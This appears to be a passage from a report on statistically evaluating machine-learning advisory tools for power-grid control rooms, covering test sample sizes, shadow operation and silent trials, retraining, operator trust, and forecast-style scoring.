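Recommended actions are harder to judge than warnings. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* says it is a major challenge to establish the truth about preventive actions, partly because a problem can have several good solutions. The researchers therefore gave each solution two penalties, one for how far equipment remained outside its limits and one for the extent of the operator's changes.

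TenneT's GridOptions uses a more practical comparison. Its developers compare new plans with strategies the operators already know, according to *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues. Each day the tool selects about 20 to 30 plans and recalculates them in the commercial program TenneT uses for operations. The paper's example shows the default layout beside an alternative, so the operator can see the overloads expected without any reconfiguration. Saving both calculations would make it much easier to judge the plans later.

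### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a control room wants to show that an advisory catches more than 95% of dangerous conditions. If the true hit rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching n dangerous conditions in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

So 59 dangerous conditions without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the hit rate is above 95%. Any miss lengthens the test.

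| Misses | Dangerous conditions needed | Time at 0.288 a day | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 205 days | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 93 | 323 days | 7.8 years |
| 2 | 124 | 431 days | 10.3 years |

The rate of 0.288 a day comes from the earlier example, in which 0.1% of 288 daily assessments are dangerous. Before the test starts, the control room has to choose how many misses it will allow, because extending the test after each miss gives a poor tool extra chances to pass. A good tool can also fail, since an advisory with a true hit rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching 59 dangers in a row. Showing that a hit rate exceeds 99% takes 299 dangers caught without a miss, or about 25 years at one danger a month.

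For the PPV, what counts is the number of alarms. If a share p of n alarms were true, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 14 of 20 alarms are true, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's true-alarm rate runs from about 48% to 85%. It would take about 80 alarms to narrow that interval to plus or minus 10 percentage points, and more than 300 to narrow it to plus or minus 5.

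The false alarm rate is much quicker to measure. If a tool gave no false alarms in 2,995 safe assessments, a little over ten days' worth, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.1%.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, so that success on one makes success on the next no more likely than the tool's overall rate implies. A storm breaches this assumption. A tool that recognises a two-hour danger in the first of its 24 assessments will probably recognise it in the other 23. Several lines may also be at risk from the same wind, with the same equipment out of service and the same faulty readings. If results within an event have a correlation of ρ, then n assessments in groups of m are worth roughly

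n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 24 and a correlation of 0.5, 59 dangerous assessments are worth about five. If all 24 assessments always succeed or fail together, the control room needs 59 separate events, and the 205 days become more than 13 years. The ten-day test of the false alarm rate is too short for the same reason, since ten calm days are poor evidence about a stormy one.

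A grid company could collect cases faster by counting a milder outcome, such as overloads instead of blackouts. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, suggests that a trial can measure an early outcome that is correlated with the one of interest. However, a tool may be better at finding mild dangers than severe ones, as Cerar and colleagues' tool was in synthetic tests.

### Replay, simulated events and shadow operation

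Developers can get the first evidence without waiting years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, recommends testing in stages: stored cases, simulator stress tests, replay in a running model of the real system, shadow operation, limited use and full use.

Historical replay feeds past data to the tool as if it were live. It can cover ten years of disturbances in a few days, including dangers that operators missed. The main risk is giving the tool information that nobody had at the time. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running machine-learning models in hospital records, gives the example of studies that exclude patients for reasons doctors could learn only after the prediction. The grid equivalent would be an archive in which engineers have corrected the recorded switch positions. An advisory might do well on that archive but badly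 on the uncorrected data that operators receive. Replay also tests the tool on an old grid, and its results prove little if the tool was trained on the same cases.

Simulated events can supply 59 separate dangers in an afternoon, including combinations that have never occurred. They show whether the tool agrees with the simulator on the dangers that engineers thought to include. If operators take part in a training simulator, they can also show how operators respond, which replay cannot. But operators in a training session expect trouble, and dangers are frequent enough to give the alarms a high positive predictive value (PPV). A cry-wolf effect that takes months of false alarms to develop would be unlikely to appear.

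Shadow operation means running the tool on live data and recording its output without showing it to the operators on shift. It tests the tool with the real data connections and the real mix of safe and dangerous conditions, and false alarms don't damage the tool's credibility because operators never see them. It also makes warnings easier to judge because operators can't react to them, though they may still remove a danger they have noticed themselves.

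This method has been used more in medicine, where it is called a silent trial, than on the grid. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted a kidney obstruction in infants. In development its AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case 90% of the time. In the silent trial its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. Without the silent trial, the doctors would have discovered the failure themselves and might not have tried the corrected model.

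A silent trial still needs someone to establish what really happened. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC and PPV, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against ground truth at the hospital concerned. No formal guidelines existed.

A silent trial also cannot show how people will respond. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers kept the AI's output from radiologists and reviewed it afterwards. This removed any risk that the software would mislead the radiologists, but nobody learned whether they would have heeded it. For a grid advisory, shadow operation can measure the PPV but not compliance, reliance or the time that checks take.

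Those measurements require limited live use. *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing cases just above the alarm threshold with cases just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except that people saw an alarm only for the cases above the threshold, so any difference in outcomes is probably due to the alarm. One grid control room would probably have far too few cases near the threshold in a year to compare outcomes this way, but the comparison might show sooner whether operators act earlier when they see an alarm.

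### When the tool or the grid changes

Retraining can change any of a tool's answers, so strictly speaking a new version starts with no record. If dangers come once a month and the developer retrains the tool every three months, each version will face only about three dangers, too few to complete the 59-danger test.

The control room can still learn from the old cases by running both versions on them and examining every disagreement. If the old version caught all 59 dangers and the new one misses two, that is a clear reason to delay the change, even though 57 of 59 is a respectable score. But if the developer trained the new version on those cases, a perfect score may only mean that it has memorised them, so some cases have to stay out of training permanently.

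Another approach is to score each version only on events that happened after its training, then combine the scores. The combined score measures the developer's retraining process rather than the current version. It is useful evidence if each retraining follows the same method, but much weaker if the developer has switched to a different kind of model.

A tool's track record can stop being a reliable guide when the grid changes, even if the tool stays the same. Manoharan's threshold failed after a change in how a controller ran the grid, and a new line or a large data centre might have the same effect. The control room could replay its stored dangerous cases with the new line in the grid model, then return the tool to shadow operation for the conditions where its answers change. It need not discard the whole record, since many assessments will resemble old ones.

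Moving the tool to another control room is a bigger change, because the network, data and operating habits all differ. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a researcher warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, offer the code and tests for their control-room assistant for use on other grids, but expect each deployment to produce its own measurements. Ten control rooms with one danger a month each could pool their records and reach 59 in about six months, but the total could hide one room where the tool works badly.

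Hospitals have not solved this problem either. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

### How trust responds to experience

Operators will form an opinion of the tool long before the statistics are conclusive. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how such opinions change. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

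A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a correct one raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. Trust rose least when participants had already chosen correctly by themselves. An error lowered trust less when participants ignored it and still got the right answer than when it led them to a wrong one. A grid advisory may therefore gain little trust from warnings that repeat what operators can already see.

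The averages give a rough break-even point. For participants who were right both before and after the recommendation, an error cost 3.7 points and a success gained 1.2, so trust would hold steady if the share of correct recommendations was

3.7 / (3.7 + 1.2) ≈ 76%

If only half of an advisory's alarms were correct (a PPV of 50%), the false alarms would lose more trust than the correct ones gained. This shouldn't be taken as setting a minimum PPV, because trust levels off over time and the calculation relies on a memory test, where mistakes can't cause blackouts. It does suggest that operators can steadily lose trust in a tool even when its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

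Recovery is slow for the same reason. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust rose gradually while a pump worked and fell sharply after each of its two faults.

Early errors may reduce trust more than later ones. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two, but they summarise a model in which trust depends on accumulated successes and failures. In a simplified version, trust is the successes' share of the total, and each failure counts three times as much as a success. Suppose an operator starts with the equivalent of seven successes and one failure, or 70% trust. A false first alarm lowers this to 7/13, or 54%, and seven true alarms in a row are needed to restore it. If the same error came after 40 true alarms, trust would fall only from 94% to 89%. The PNNL participant's trust in ACAT dropped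 by the second scenario and never recovered, which fits this pattern, although this is only one person.

This is a strong reason to find faults in shadow operation. If a fault reaches the operators, the developers could run the old false alarms through the repaired version and show which ones would no longer sound. That would at least give operators a reason to revise their opinion without waiting months for new alarms, but nobody seems to have tested it in a control room.

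It is unclear whether telling operators how reliable the tool is would work as well as a track record. Participants in the memory experiment did not know the aid's accuracy, yet by the end their average trust was 57 when it was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. They had feedback on every trial, which operators will not have. Schuler and Yang's students also had feedback but still reached opposite conclusions about the same detector. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students had both practice and a table of error rates, so the results do not show which mattered more.

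Control room operators are unlikely to be able to judge an advisory from experience alone because each sees so few alarms. At a PPV of 50%, the five-minute advisory would give about 166 alarms a year, and each of five shift teams would see about 33 of them. If 17 of a team's 33 alarms were true, the 95% interval for PPV would run from 35% to 67%. Pooling the year's alarms from all five teams would narrow this to between 42% and 58%. Two teams could form quite different opinions of the same tool by chance, and they would need the pooled record to find this out.

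### Routine scoring, as in weather forecasting

Weather services have long routinely published scores for their forecasts. The US National Weather Service compares its tornado warnings with damage surveys and public reports to calculate the share of tornadoes it warned of and the share of warnings that were false. Researchers have used these scores to compare casualties across areas with different false alarm ratios. The scoring has faults. For example, a tornado that crosses empty country at night may leave no witness, so a correct warning is counted as false. But forecasters score every warning by the same rules, whether or not anyone complained.

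For forecasts that state a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take the two calibrated tools described earlier, which assessed 1,000 conditions, 100 of them dangerous. The tool that always stated a 10% risk scores 0.09. The one that gave 100 conditions a risk of 70% and the rest 3.3% scores about 0.05, an improvement of 44%. The Brier score therefore separates two tools that a test of calibration alone would rate as equal.

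A raw Brier score is misleading when danger is rare. If 0.1% of conditions are dangerous, a tool that always gives a risk of zero scores 0.001, which looks nearly perfect. Forecasters therefore report the improvement over a forecast that always gives the long-run average, and a grid company should do the same.

A monthly notice to operators could list, for each version of the tool, the number of alarms per shift, the PPV with its interval, every known miss, the unresolved cases and the hours the tool was out of service. A grid company would build a track record more slowly than a weather forecaster, who can check a rain forecast the next day and does so hundreds of times a year. The company may have only a few dangerous events to report. It should publish the number of events beside the hit rate, because a year without a miss may have had no dangerous events.

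### What a good record does to checking

A long record of success also changes how operators behave when the tool is silent. Over Schuler and Yang's 100 trials, the share of silences that students accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%, although 11 of the detector's 70 silences were wrong. In the first quarter, eight of the 41 students accepted more than 90% of silences unchecked, and by the last quarter 20 did.

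The students' scores for detecting threats stayed about the same, and they did better at their other task because they spent more time on it. Operators who stop duplicating a reliable tool's work may also be using their time well. But a student lost at most five points for missing a threat, and the detector's accuracy never changed. A grid advisory could perform well for five years and then stall without any visible sign, as FirstEnergy's alarm processor did. Operators who had good reason to trust its silence would be the slowest to notice.

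When operators check less, the record also becomes less reliable, because their checks are one way that misses are discovered. The automatic recalculation of periods when the advisory was silent should therefore continue after the trial ends, using measurements that do not pass through the advisory. Asking operators to make random checks is a weaker safeguard, because they would almost never find anything and would probably come to treat the checks as a formality. Practice in a training simulator, where the advisory sometimes stays silent during a simulated overload or freezes on an old screen, would let them experience a miss without adding false alarms to the live system.
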